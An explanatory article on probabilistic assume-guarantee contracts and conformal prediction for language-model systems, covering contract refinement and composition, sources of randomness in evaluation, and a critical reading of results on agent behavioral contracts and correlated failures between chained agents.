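# Probabilistic contracts and conformal prediction guarantees for language model outputs

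## Contracts between components, and why language models make them probabilistic

A language model is a program that continues a text. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next, picks one at random according to those probabilities, and repeats until the answer is complete. Companies build language models into larger systems that answer customers' questions, write software or operate other programs, and people who rely on these systems need to know how often each part does its job. Probabilistic contracts and conformal prediction are two ways to give that number a precise meaning. In engineering, a contract specifies what one part of a system does as long as its surroundings behave in an agreed way. A probabilistic contract also specifies how likely the part is to do it. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that tests a model on examples with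 known answers and uses the results to bound how often it will miss the right answer on new examples.

### Assumptions and guarantees

The general theory of contracts grew out of the car and aircraft industries. From the 1980s, manufacturers bought whole subsystems from suppliers and found design errors late, when they put the parts together. Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007) worked out the mathematics for this setting in *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems*, as part of SPEEDS, a European project on embedded systems (the computers inside such machines). They traced the idea to Bertrand Meyer, whose programming language Eiffel let programmers state what must hold before a routine runs and what will hold after it. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026), a paper on networked control systems,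 still uses the 2007 definitions nearly unchanged.

A component is any part of a system with inputs and outputs, such as a brake controller, a search engine, or a language model together with its standing instructions. Its contract is a pair (A, G). The assumption A describes the surroundings, and the guarantee G describes what the component delivers when A holds. To make this exact, call one complete history of everything that passes through the inputs and outputs a behavior. The component M is then the set of all behaviors it can produce, A is the set of behaviors in which the surroundings are as assumed, and G is the set in which the guarantee holds. M satisfies the contract when every behavior of M that lies in A also lies in G:

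M ∩ A ⊆ G

A component breaks the contract if any of its behaviors is in A but not in G, however rare that behavior is. The component may do anything outside A, so it trivially satisfies any contract whose assumption is never met. A contract is therefore useful only to someone who has reason to think that A holds.

Refinement is the relation that lets an engineer swap one part for another. A contract (A′, G′) refines (A, G) when it assumes no more and guarantees no less, that is, when A′ contains A and G contains G′. Any component that satisfies the refining contract also satisfies the original one, because M ∩ A ⊆ M ∩ A′ ⊆ G′ ⊆ G. (Benveniste and colleagues call the relation dominance, and keep "refinement" for components.)

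Composition connects components and derives a contract for the whole. Both components' guarantees hold, so the guarantee of the whole is G = G₁ ∩ G₂. The assumption of the whole can be weaker than the two assumptions combined, because each component may already provide some of what the other needs. Delahaye and Caillaud (2008), in *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts*, explain that a behavior is within this assumption if it meets both components' assumptions or if the two guarantees together already exclude it. In symbols, A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂), where ¬ means "every behavior outside". The formula presupposes that each guarantee already includes all behaviors outside its own assumption. Adding them is harmless because the contract makes no demand on those behaviors.

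### A drafter and a checker

Suppose a company runs a help service for its products. A search step finds pages in the manuals that seem relevant to a customer's question. One language model, the drafter, writes an answer from those pages. A second model, the checker, compares the draft with the pages and decides whether the customer sees it. In words, the contracts might be as follows.

| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
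|---|---|---|
| Drafter | The retrieved pages include one that answers the question. | The draft answers the question, and every claim in it cites a passage from those pages. |
| Checker | Every claim in the draft cites a passage from the retrieved pages. | The customer receives the draft if each cited passage supports its claim, and otherwise a notice that no answer is available. |
| Both, connected | The retrieved pages include one that answers the question. | The customer receives either an answer to the question in which a cited passage supports every claim, or the notice. |

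The checker's assumption no longer appears in the last row. Whenever the search finds the right page, the drafter's guarantee holds, so every claim carries a citation. The checker assumes this, so its guarantee holds too. Engineers say that the drafter's guarantee discharges the checker's assumption. The formula gives the same result because a behavior with the right page but without citations violates the drafter's guarantee, so it falls into the part that the guarantees exclude.

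The drafter's contract deliberately doesn't guarantee that the cited passages support the claims. The checker's job is to verify that, and it would be unnecessary if the drafter could guarantee it. Neither contract covers the search because, as Benveniste and colleagues point out, a component can make guarantees only about the outputs it controls, and neither model controls which pages the search returns. Responsibility for that stays with the search step or with whoever writes the manuals.

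Refinement is useful when the company wants to replace the drafter. If the new drafter also handles answers scattered over several pages and keeps every draft under 200 words, its contract assumes less and guarantees more than the old one, so the company can install it without re-examining the checker.

### Where the exact version breaks down

For this to work as stated, the drafter must never fail while its assumption holds, which is nearly impossible when its output is sampled. Unless the sampling step discards unlikely continuations, every text has some probability above zero, so the set M of behaviors the drafter can produce contains, for every question, a draft with no citations and a draft that answers some other question. Under the exact definition, the drafter then violates its contract whether such drafts occur once in ten drafts or once in ten million, although the difference matters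 a great deal to a buyer.

In practice, the same prompt can produce both good and bad answers. In *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026) of Adobe studied a deployed system that, much like the example, searches product documentation and writes an answer. They ran 739 questions through it ten times each and compared every pair of answers to the same question. A language model judged 8,092 of the 33,255 pairs not equivalent. Most of the differences began before the system wrote its answer, chiefly in what it chose to search for. But in 185 pairs, the two runs followed the same steps and still made directly contradictory factual claims. All four models tested in the 8,000 runs of *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) also behaved inconsistently on identical inputs.

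Operators can reduce randomness by setting the model's temperature to zero. Temperature controls how freely the model samples, and at zero the model always takes the most likely continuation. Small differences between runs remain even then. In *MemCode* (2026), a paper on long-term memory for language-model agents, six runs of one benchmark at temperature zero differed by up to 13 correct answers out of 1,540, partly because of how the hosting service executes requests and partly because of the automatic judge. Better engineering might remove these differences.

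It would not make the exact contract true, because the drafter may still fail on some inputs. The assumption in the table describes what the search should deliver. Someone would have to narrow it to the questions and pages on which the drafter never fails, and nobody can describe that set. A conventional routine can exclude bad input by accepting only, say, whole numbers from 1 to 100, but a prompt can be any text at all. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, give this as one of two reasons why the established methods for verifying contracts do not carry over to prompted models. The other is random execution. Small changes of wording may also matter. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, test agents on reworded instructions because an agent that understands "cancel my subscription" may fail on "end my plan".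 Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, go further and argue that the possible failures of language-model agents are open-ended, so designers cannot list them in advance. Restricting A to prompts already tested would make the contract close to true, but it would then not cover new questions from customers.

### Three sources of chance

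Once a contract carries a probability, the reader of it has to ask what the probability is over. Three different things vary.

The sampling of the output varies while the prompt stays the same. It is what one sees on asking the same question again.

Prompts vary from customer to customer. Some are easy for the drafter and some are hopeless, so its overall success rate depends on the mix it receives.

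Even if the true success rate is fixed, a company can only estimate it from a few hundred trials. A drafter that fails on 3% of prompts has about a one in twenty chance of passing 100 independent tests in a row.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, puts all three into one equation. Let x be the model's average score on a question over many answers, and let σ² be the variance of its scores on that one question. If a tester draws n questions independently and records one answer to each, the variance of the measured average is

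(Var(x) + E[σ²]) / n

Var(x) is the variance due to the draw of the prompt, E[σ²] (the average of σ² over questions) is the variance due to sampling, and n is the number of questions in the test. In Miller's example, the chance of a right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, so Var(x) is 1/12 and E[σ²] is 1/6. With 100 questions, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in the measured average) is 5 percentage points. Recording many answers to each question shrinks only the sampling part, so the standard error can't fall below 2.9 points without more questions.

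Miller also uses this case to warn against lowering the temperature. At temperature zero the model always gives its more likely answer, so on true-or-false questions it is always right where its chance of being right was above one half and always wrong where it was below. The average score stays at one half, but the variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. The randomness now comes only from which question is drawn, so a customer whose question the model gets wrong can no longer get a right answer by asking again.

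The Adobe figures show how much the distinction matters for the drafter's assumption that the right page is among those retrieved. On an average run, the system found the designated page for 61.5% of questions. If every question had that same chance on every run, independently, fewer than 1% of questions would succeed in all ten runs and virtually all would succeed at least once. Gupta and colleagues found that 50.9% succeeded in all ten runs and 69.4% succeeded at least once. So the system found the page every time for about half of the questions, never for three in ten, and only on some runs for the remaining 18.5%. Repeating the search can help that last group but does next to nothing for the others. (These figures somewhat understate success, because another page may also contain the answer.) A contract that states 61.5% would be accurate as an average but misleading for nearly every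 individual question.

Two systems with the same average accuracy can differ in how their errors are spread across questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, describes two sets of test questions, one about small tables of data and the other about whether logical arguments are valid. A group of language models averaged about 83% on both. On the table questions, the models answered each question more consistently, but their accuracy varied more from question to question. The report also distinguishes accuracy on a fixed test from accuracy on the broader population of similar questions. Its confidence intervals for the broader population are wider because they allow for the choice of test questions. A contract about future customers needs the wider intervals, and it also depends on those customers' questions being similar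 to the test questions.

### Two lines of work

Contract theory accommodates probability by loosening satisfaction. A year after the SPEEDS report, Delahaye and Caillaud wanted engineers to be able to analyze the reliability of a large system part by part. They left A and G unchanged and let a component satisfy a contract with a certain probability, its satisfaction level. Li, Nuzzo and colleagues (2017), in *Stochastic Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Cyber-Physical System Design Under Probabilistic Requirements*, instead wrote the probabilities into A and G, so that a guarantee might be that a room stays at a comfortable temperature with a probability of at least 80%. More recently, *A DbC Inspired Neurosymbolic Layer for Trustworthy Agent Design* (2025) applies Meyer's conditions to language models and treats success as a probability, and Bensalem and colleagues propose a chain of safety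 layers for agents in which each layer's guarantee, with its probability, serves as the assumption of the next. All these versions provide rules for connecting parts, but the probability for each individual part has to come from elsewhere.

Conformal prediction comes from statistics and machine learning and was not originally about language models. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Glenn Shafer gave it its standard account in their 2005 book *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*. The method works with any model, good or bad, and needs a calibration set of labelled examples that were not used in training. A nonconformity score measures how badly a candidate answer fits a prompt, according to the model. The method sets a threshold from the scores of the correct answers in the calibration set, and for a new prompt it returns every candidate whose score does not exceed the threshold.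 This set comes with a lower bound on its marginal coverage, which is the chance, averaged over prompts and calibration sets, that the set contains a correct answer. A poor model produces large sets. The bound holds for a calibration set of any size, so it already accounts for the limited number of tests, and it does not require anyone to understand how the model works. However, the calibration examples and the new prompt must be exchangeable, or equally likely to have come in any order. For the help service this means, roughly, that next month's customers ask the same kinds of questions as last month's.

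## What it means for a component to satisfy a contract with a given probability

### Chance in the surroundings

Delahaye and Caillaud define the satisfaction level by placing all randomness outside the component. They divide a contract's variables into those the component controls and those it doesn't. The contract's author assigns a probability distribution to some of the uncontrolled variables. The others are non-deterministic, meaning that they may take any value, with no stated probabilities. Because the distribution is part of the contract, a buyer can give it to a supplier and ask for a component that satisfies the contract in, say, 90% of the cases drawn from it.

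Write ω for one complete history of the probabilistic inputs. Component M satisfies the contract at level β when

P({ω : every behavior of M in which those inputs follow ω lies in G}) ≥ β

A history counts in the component's favor only if the guarantee holds whatever the non-deterministic inputs do.

A language model fits this scheme if the random numbers used to sample its words are treated as an extra input, whose distribution the company knows exactly. Once these numbers are fixed, the drafter always writes the same answer to the same question and pages. If the company attaches a distribution to the questions, β is a lower bound on the success rate averaged over both questions and sampling. If it leaves the questions non-deterministic, the definition is much stricter, because the same random numbers must yield a good draft for every possible question.

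Suppose there are 100 possible questions, and a drafter's randomness is a single uniform draw from 1 to 100. Question i gets a bad draft only on draw i. Each question then gets a good draft with probability 0.99, but every draw gives some question a bad draft, so the satisfaction level is 0. A second drafter that writes bad drafts for all the questions on one draw, and good drafts on the rest, has a satisfaction level of 0.99. A customer with one question could not tell the two drafters apart. The definition in effect protects against an opponent who sees the random draw before choosing what to ask.

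### Every input, or inputs on average

Hampus and Nyberg reverse the order of the requirement in *Verifying Refinement of Probabilistic Contracts Using Timed Automata (With Proofs)*. A component assigns to each input history a probability distribution over outputs. It satisfies a contract with bound p if, for every input that meets the assumption A, the output meets the guarantee G with probability at least p. Both drafters in the example reach 0.99 under this definition, which matches what a customer experiences. The definition is still strict, because a drafter that almost always fails on one question that meets A violates the contract, however rarely anyone asks that question.

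Hampus and Nyberg also give an algorithm that checks refinement, which they illustrate with a power supply made of two generators. The main generator delivers at least 1 kW for the first six hours with a probability of at least 70%. The backup needs time to charge, so its contract assumes that the main generator runs for at least three hours. If it does, the backup covers the first two hours after the main generator stops with a probability of at least 80%. The system should deliver 1 kW for seven hours with a probability above 45%. The main generator lasts six hours in at least 70% of cases, and the backup covers any gap that follows in at least 80% of those, so the system delivers 1 kW for seven hours with a probability of at least 56%, which meets the requirement.

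The algorithm arrives at a lower figure, 50%. It sorts all possible histories into classes by which assumptions and guarantees they meet, and gives each class an unknown probability. It then uses linear inequalities to look for probabilities that satisfy the component contracts but violate the system's. The inequalities require the backup to meet its guarantee with 80% probability only on average over the histories that meet its assumption, so all of its failures could fall in cases where the main generator lasted six hours. This leaves 70% − 20% = 50%, which is still above the required 45%. If the system's contract had required 55%, the algorithm would have found a counterexample that no real pair of generators could produce. It therefore returns only "true" or "unknown".

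### Chance written into the contract

The probabilities that Li and colleagues write into A and G take the form of chance constraints:

P(μ(v) ≤ 0) ≥ p

where v is a random quantity and μ is a function that is zero or negative exactly when all is well. The constraint as a whole is either true or false, so satisfying a contract remains a matter of yes or no. A drafter's contract in this style might read: if the search finds a page with the answer for at least 90% of questions, then at least 85% of drafts answer the question. Its assumption concerns a rate, so no single run can show whether it held. If the search manages only 89%, the contract requires nothing of the drafter.

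Li and colleagues use a version of signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how quantities change over time, in which probabilities can apply only to the state of affairs at one moment. They can write "at every moment, the answer is right with a probability of at least 95%", but not "with a probability of at least 95%, the answer is right at every moment". If errors are independent and each answer has a 95% chance of being right, a conversation of 20 answers is free of errors only 36% of the time. They accept the restriction because it lets them check contracts by solving optimization problems with standard software.

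They can also check a contract before anyone builds the system, because they know its governing equations. In one of their examples, the noise follows a normal distribution, and the requirement that a variable stay below 1 with a probability of at least 70% becomes an ordinary inequality containing the 70th percentile of that distribution. Nobody has such equations for a language model, so a company can only test its drafter and estimate whether it meets a chance constraint.

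### Two numbers for the same component

Suppose the retrieved pages contain an answer in only 10% of runs, and the drafter fails in half of those. The drafter then breaks its contract in 5% of all runs, so P(A implies G), the probability that the assumption fails or the guarantee holds, is 0.95. P(G given A), the probability that the guarantee holds when the assumption does, is 0.50. Delahaye and Caillaud's level β bounds P(A implies G), because their guarantees include all behaviors outside the assumption.

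One equation connects the two numbers:

1 − P(A implies G) = P(A) × (1 − P(G given A))

So a component at level β is sure to have P(G given A) of at least 1 − (1 − β)/P(A), and no more than that. For a level of 0.95 this gives:

| How often the assumption holds | Smallest possible P(G given A) |
|---|---|
| Always | 95% |
| 61.5% of runs, the rate at which Adobe's search found the designated page | 92% |
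| 10% of runs | 50% |
| 5% of runs | 0% |

An integrator, the engineer who connects the parts, needs P(G given A) because the integrator's job is to make the assumption true. P(A implies G) gives the component credit for every run in which the assumption was false. In the example, if the integrator improves the search until it always finds the right page, the drafter's P(A implies G) drops from 0.95 to 0.50, even though the drafter hasn't changed. P(A implies G) has a narrower use. Someone who already runs the complete service and expects its traffic to stay the same can subtract it from 1 to get how often the drafter will be at fault.

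P(G given A) is harder to measure. When the assumption holds in 10% of runs, only about 100 of 1,000 logged runs count towards the estimate, and someone has to check every run to see whether the pages contained an answer. P(G given A) also still depends on the mix of questions for which the search succeeded. The bound of Hampus and Nyberg doesn't depend on the mix, because it applies to each input separately. A component that meets their bound p has a P(G given A) of at least p under any mix, and P(A implies G) is never smaller than P(G given A). But testing can't cover every input, so it supports at most a statement about P(G given A) for a declared mix of questions.

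### Contracts for whole sessions

A drafter writes one answer, but an agent, a language model that takes a series of actions such as looking up records or calling other programs, can go wrong at any step. *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a preprint by a single author at the consultancy Accenture, proposes contracts that cover complete sessions. The preconditions describe the starting state and serve as A. The guarantee is a set of rules for the agent's states and actions. Hard rules, such as never disclosing personal data, must hold at every step. Soft rules, such as keeping a professional tone, may be broken if the agent recovers soon afterwards.

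Let C_hard(t) be the share of hard rules met at step t, C_soft(t) the share of soft rules, and T the last step. An agent satisfies its contract at (p, δ, k) if two conditions hold:

P( C_hard(t) = 1 for every t from 0 to T, given the preconditions ) ≥ p

P( whenever C_soft(t) < 1 − δ, some t′ from t to min(t + k, T) has C_soft(t′) ≥ 1 − δ, given the preconditions ) ≥ p

Here δ is the share of soft rules that the agent may break without consequence, and k is the number of steps it is allowed for recovery if it breaks more. Both probabilities are conditional on the preconditions holding, as an integrator needs, and both cover the whole session. Bhardwaj also derives how much recovery helps over long sessions, a result that belongs with the rules for combining probabilities.

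The preconditions apply only at the start, so the agent must still meet the contract if a user tries to manipulate it halfway through. The soft condition limits how long each lapse lasts but not how many occur, so with k = 1 an agent may lapse at every other step. A lapse at the last step always counts as a failure because no step remains in which to recover.

### What the evaluation measured

Bhardwaj reports 1,980 sessions with seven models from six vendors. In the main experiment, each model handled ten financial-advice tasks in six-turn sessions, 30 times with a contract and 30 times without. With a contract, the model's instructions contained the rules, software monitored each turn, and a soft violation triggered one request to try again. Without a contract, the model received only the background to the task. GPT-4o-mini, one of the seven models, judged every turn against 12 rules. Bhardwaj's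 main findings are that models with a contract complied with 88–100% of the hard rules, and that monitoring detected 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations per session that went undetected without one.

The 88–100% figure is the average share of hard rules met, not an estimate of p, the probability that a session has no hard violations. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.946 under contract and averaged 1.93 hard violations per session, which fits six hard rules checked on six turns, or 36 checks per session. With these averages, p would be close to zero if most sessions contained about two violations, but could be near 0.95 if all the violations fell in a few very bad sessions. The comparison with the uncontracted version is also hard to follow, because the share of hard rules broken fell from 8.6% to 5.4% while hard violations per session fell only from 2.07 to 1.93.

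The soft violations raise a more serious problem. An unmonitored agent reports no violations by construction, so a count of zero from a live uncontracted agent would not be evidence of compliance. Bhardwaj therefore argues that the contract reveals lapses that were there all along. But the same evaluator later checked the uncontracted sessions and found an average of 0.10 soft violations per session, against 6.15 under contract. If the lapses had been there all along, it should have found them. Either the contracted agents followed the soft rules less well, perhaps because the added instructions changed their answers, or the evaluator treated the two groups differently.

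GPT-5.2 averaged 6.07 soft violations over six turns, and the reported effect size implies that sessions differed by only about a quarter of a violation. Its soft compliance was 0.831, close to five rules out of six. This pattern would be expected if a single soft rule failed on practically every turn. Whether a session met the soft condition would then depend entirely on δ. Every session would fail with δ = 0.1, the value in Bhardwaj's example of a financial adviser, because compliance would never return to 0.9, but every session would pass with δ = 0.2. The preprint nevertheless reports a recovery rate of 100% for this model.

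A further experiment removed parts of the contract to see which ones mattered. It measured drift, a score for how far the agent's behavior has moved from its specification, which includes a penalty for broken rules. Bhardwaj describes the sessions as independent, but for each of the four models tested, average drift was identical to three decimal places under all five versions of the contract. Independent samples from a language model would not agree so closely, and drift should have changed when the rules were removed. Most likely, the experiment scored one set of sessions five times.

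### The drift bound

The preprint also contains a theorem that contracts keep drift within bounds. It starts from the assumption that drift D follows the equation

dD = (α − γD) dt + σ dW

in which α is a steady push away from the specification, γ is the strength with which enforcement pulls the agent back, and σ dW is random noise. This is an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a standard model of something that wanders but keeps returning to a fixed level. In the long run its average is α/γ. The mathematics is textbook material, and the result follows from the term −γD, which assumes that enforcement pulls harder the further the agent strays. Whether enforcement does this to a language model is the open question. The theorem's condition for bounded drift, γ > α, adds little, since it puts the average below 1 and the drift score cannot exceed 1 anyway.

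The measurements don't settle whether contracts keep drift bounded. In 12-turn sessions, drift for GPT-5.2 stayed near 0.083 for eight turns, then rose to 0.169 by the last. All four models tested drifted more in the second half. The assumed equation predicts roughly the opposite pattern: average drift that starts below its long-run level rises fastest at the beginning and then flattens out. The bound of 0.27 in the abstract corresponds to the highest value observed, 0.264, in sessions that ended while drift was still rising. Bhardwaj computed no drift score for uncontracted agents, so the two groups can't be compared.

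The definition of (p, δ, k)-satisfaction doesn't depend on any of this, so another team could adopt it and measure p directly, but it would need reliable detectors first. Bhardwaj acknowledges that the enforcement software doesn't read the agent's text itself, so a rule about tone needs another program to score the tone first. Any p that a team measures is therefore the probability of passing those detectors.

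### When an agent is a probabilistic automaton

One could conceivably find p without testing. Bhardwaj points out that both conditions translate into formulas that a probabilistic model checker accepts. This program works through every state of a model and computes the probability of an event, such as the system ever reaching an unsafe state. The model must be a probabilistic automaton, which has a finite set of states and a probability for each move that depends only on the current state.

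Koohestani, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?*, work out when an agent has this form. They describe an agent as a fixed control program with memory, in which the language model only chooses among the actions the program permits. A function maps each detailed situation to one of finitely many abstract states. If the memory has a fixed limit, a finite automaton can describe the possible action sequences. If the agent can also call sub-tasks that always return to where they started, the description needs a stack, and verification methods exist for that case too. If the agent can freely read and write unlimited memory, it is as general as any computer program, and no procedure can answer every question about its behavior.

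A finite description of the possible sequences is easier to get than the right probabilities. *Automata from Agent Traces* compresses the recorded runs in each of twelve public datasets into a machine of 7 to 43 states, which reproduces held-out runs with a fitness of at least 0.997. According to its project page, the method first replaces each message with a symbol from a short list, so the machine describes the order of the steps but not what the agent wrote. High fitness shows that the machine allows the sequences that occur, but it doesn't show that the next step depends only on the current state, and a language model's next step depends on the entire conversation so far.

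The error this causes can be large. Suppose that when the help service starts writing a draft, it has the right page in half of the runs and the wrong page in the other half. It then fails 2% of the time with the right page and 40% of the time with the wrong one. An automaton with a single drafting state records a failure rate of 21%. If the service may try once more with the same pages, the automaton gives a probability of 0.21 × 0.21, or about 4%, that both attempts fail. The true probability is about 8%, because the runs that fail once are mostly those with the wrong page. Splitting the state according to whether the search succeeded fixes this case, but someone has to know to look for that difference. Even then, the model checker's answer depends on probabilities estimated from recorded runs, and so on the customers who happened to produce them.

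## How probabilities combine when components are connected

The help service that retried with the same pages failed about twice as often as multiplying the two attempts' failure probabilities would suggest, because both attempts depended on the same search. Similarly, when an engineer connects two components, tests give a probability for each one, but the probability for the whole system also depends on whether the components tend to fail on the same occasions.

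### The product rule

Delahaye and Caillaud prove that if component M₁ satisfies its contract at level β₁ and M₂ satisfies its contract at level β₂, the connected pair satisfies the composed contract at level β₁ × β₂. Two components at level 0.9 give a system at level 0.81.

The proof relies on how strict the satisfaction level is. A history of M₁'s random inputs is good if M₁ meets its guarantee G₁ whatever values its other inputs take, and good histories for M₂ are defined the same way. Good histories have probability at least β₁ for M₁ and at least β₂ for M₂. If both components get good histories, M₁ meets G₁ even when some of its other inputs come from M₂, because a good history covers every value those inputs could take. M₂ meets G₂ for the same reason, so G₁ ∩ G₂, the guarantee of the composed contract, holds. If the two draws are independent, both histories are good with probability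 at least β₁ × β₂. No general rule can give a higher bound, because two components that share no variables reach exactly this product.

Delahaye and Caillaud include independence in their definition of composition. Two contracts can be composed only if their sets of random inputs don't overlap and neither component controls a random input of the other. The joint distribution is then the product of the two separate ones. The random numbers that the drafter and the checker each use for sampling meet this condition, but the retrieved pages don't, because both models read them. If both contracts attach a distribution to the pages, the contracts can't be composed. The company can instead leave the pages non-deterministic. The product rule then applies, but β₁ and β₂ have to hold whatever the search returns.

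A different overlap arises if the checker's supplier tested it on typical drafts and wrote their distribution into its contract. In the connected service the drafts come from the drafter, so they are no longer a random input. Delahaye and Caillaud solve this by giving the checker a new contract in which the drafts are non-deterministic, and by placing an extra component called a wrapper in front of it. The wrapper receives a random draft from the old distribution, the drafter's actual draft, and a switch setting, and it passes on the draft the switch selects. The switch is also non-deterministic, so the arrangement covers both the tested situation and the connected one.

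The wrapper makes composition possible, but it doesn't preserve the checker's level. Suppose the checker always fails on one kind of draft, which makes up 5% of the typical sample, and succeeds on the rest. Its level is 0.95 on that sample, but 0 if the guarantee must hold for every possible draft.

Delahaye and Caillaud also use a product when an assumption turns out to be wrong. In their example, two suppliers deliver parts at levels α and β under a contract that assumes a certain fault never occurs, and the buyer then learns that it can. The buyer keeps the parts and multiplies αβ by γ, the probability that the system is still safe given that the old guarantee holds. This is the chain rule of probability, and it is sound if γ describes the system in use. Delahaye and Caillaud want to compute γ from the two contracts alone, which can give too high a value for a system that meets the old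 guarantee mostly in cases where the new one fails.

### Bounds that hold without independence

Some limits apply however the components depend on each other. Both components can't succeed more often than the less reliable one does. They also can't fail, between them, on more runs than their two failure rates add up to. For m components with success probabilities p₁ to pₘ, this gives the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds:

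max(0, p₁ + … + pₘ − (m − 1)) ≤ P(all succeed) ≤ the smallest pᵢ

The lower bound applies when failures never coincide, and the upper bound when they coincide as much as possible. For two components that each succeed 90% of the time, the possibilities are as follows.

| | Failures never coincide | Independent | Failures always coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Exactly one fails | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0 |
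| Both fail | 0 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

One quantity accounts for the differences between the columns. The covariance of the two successes, written Cov, is positive when the components tend to succeed and fail together:

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + Cov

P(both fail) = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) + Cov

In the example, Cov can lie anywhere between −0.01 and 0.09. If it is positive, multiplication underestimates the probability that both components succeed and the probability that both fail. A chain, where every component has to succeed, is then more reliable than the engineer calculated. A redundant design, such as two reviewers where only one has to catch an error, fails only when both components fail, so it is less reliable than calculated. In the table, multiplication could make the system look ten times safer than it is.

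For a short chain of reliable components, the lower bound that holds without assuming independence is close to the product of the probabilities. Bhardwaj considers five agents that each meet their contracts with probability 0.95, connected by four handoffs that each succeed with probability 0.98. Multiplication gives 71.4%, and the lower bound is 67%. The bound becomes useless for weaker components, because it drops to zero when the average reliability of m components is 1 − 1/m or less. Four components at 75% have a lower bound of zero, while multiplication gives 32%.

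With language models, dependence between failures comes mainly from the inputs. Two models that receive the same question draw their random numbers separately, so their failures on that question are independent. But if both models always fail on the same 10% of questions and always succeed on the rest, each is 90% reliable and both fail together 10% of the time. The probability that both fail is the average over questions of the product of their failure rates. This exceeds the product of their average failure rates whenever the same questions are hard for both.

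### Assumptions that hold only with a probability

In a chain, the later component often depends on what the earlier one delivers, so its contract can't take a good input for granted. Marta Kwiatkowska and colleagues published a rule for this case in 2013. Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen (2025), in *Compositional Reasoning for Parametric Probabilistic Automata*, illustrate it with a sender that transmits a message through a broadcast channel to a receiver. Engineers establish three facts, each about one component:

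- The sender faces a collision with a probability below 0.1.
- If the probability of a collision is below 0.1, the channel broadcasts the message with a probability of at least 0.8.
- If the probability of a broadcast is at least 0.8, the receiver gets the message with a probability of at least 0.7.

The rule then gives a probability of at least 0.7 that the message arrives. It does not multiply the three numbers, because each already allows for failures further up the chain. A receiver that picks up 87.5% of the messages broadcast would satisfy the last statement, since 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.7.

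The components are probabilistic automata, which may also contain choices with no stated probabilities. A strategy is a rule for making those choices, and each "if" statement must hold under every strategy that satisfies its condition. The proof converts any strategy for the connected system into a strategy for each component alone that gives the component's own events the same probabilities. The sender meets its bound under every strategy, so it also meets it inside the connected system. The channel's condition is therefore true there, so its guarantee holds, and the same argument applies to each later component in the chain.

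Components can influence each other through the actions they share, but when two of them make random moves at the same step, composition multiplies the probabilities, treating the moves as independent. A common cause of failure, such as a hard question, therefore has to appear in the model as an event to which both components react. If the engineers leave it out, the rule will still give a valid proof, but about a model that doesn't match the real system.

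The extensions cover probabilities that are not known exactly. Mertens and colleagues first let them depend on unknown parameters, such as the rate of interference on a network. The conclusion then holds for all parameter values for which both components' statements hold. *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty* (Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen, 2026) instead gives each transition a set of possible probabilities, such as an interval. At every step, an opponent called nature picks a value from the set, and its choice may depend on everything that has happened so far. The rule remains valid if the sets are convex, as intervals are. It does not carry over directly if nature must choose once and for all, or if engineers combine components by multiplying the endpoints of the intervals.

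A company that tests its drafter typically gets an interval for the failure rate, say 2% to 5%. If the true rate is fixed but unknown, the version with parameters fits, but it is much harder to compute. Both versions require someone to describe the drafter as an automaton first.

### Do two agents fail on the same tasks?

Bhardwaj wrote in February 2026 that his independence condition holds for agents that run on separate instances of a model or come from different providers, though he warned about agents that share an underlying model. Six months later, Bhardwaj and colleagues tested how strongly failures coincide. They fixed their hypotheses, sample sizes and main analysis before generating any results. Their main experiment had 18,000 short retail and finance tasks, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit. Ordinary program code, not a language model, scored every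 answer.

In each mission, agent A worked on the task and handed its result to agent B. A was always Mistral Small, a mid-sized open model. B was either the same model, a smaller model from the same vendor, or Gemma 3, a model of similar quality from a different vendor. Each pairing ran on 6,000 missions. The table gives their results, with the last two columns calculated from their counts.

| Agent B | A failed | B failed | Both failed, among missions with any failure | Both succeeded | Both succeeded, by multiplication |
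|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 39.4% | 37.2% | 90.0% | 59.7% | 38.1% |
| Smaller model, same vendor | 39.3% | 50.8% | 73.6% | 48.1% | 29.9% |
| Model from another vendor | 37.9% | 36.9% | 79.4% | 58.3% | 39.2% |

Multiplying the component probabilities understated the success rate of the whole chain by 18 to 22 percentage points, so here it erred on the safe side. Bhardwaj and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that multiplication is unsafe when agents share a model, and they specified that a chain succeeding more often than the product would support it. For a chain, that result shows the opposite. Their theory correctly distinguishes chains from redundancy, and their warning concerns redundancy, but the 90.0% figure they cite for it comes from the chain.

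In a chain, A's error can also cause B's. B, a second copy of the same model, failed on 1.4% of missions when A succeeded and on 92% when A failed. When the much stronger Grok 4.5 replaced A in an additional run of 1,901 missions and Mistral Small remained as B, B's failure rate fell from 37.2% to 5.9%. Most of B's failures in the main experiment therefore seem to come from bad input, and they can be explained without a blind spot shared by the two copies.

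Better evidence on redundancy comes from two smaller designs, which Bhardwaj and colleagues classed as secondary. Two agents worked in parallel in one design and three agents voted in the other, and no agent saw another's output. In the voting design, which ran on about 1,300 missions per version, two copies of the same model both failed on 83% of the missions where either failed. Replacing one copy with a different model reduced this to 62–64%. Two of the three voters ran the same model in every version, and their overlap stayed at 83–85%, so changes in the tasks or the hosting service between runs probably didn't cause the drop.

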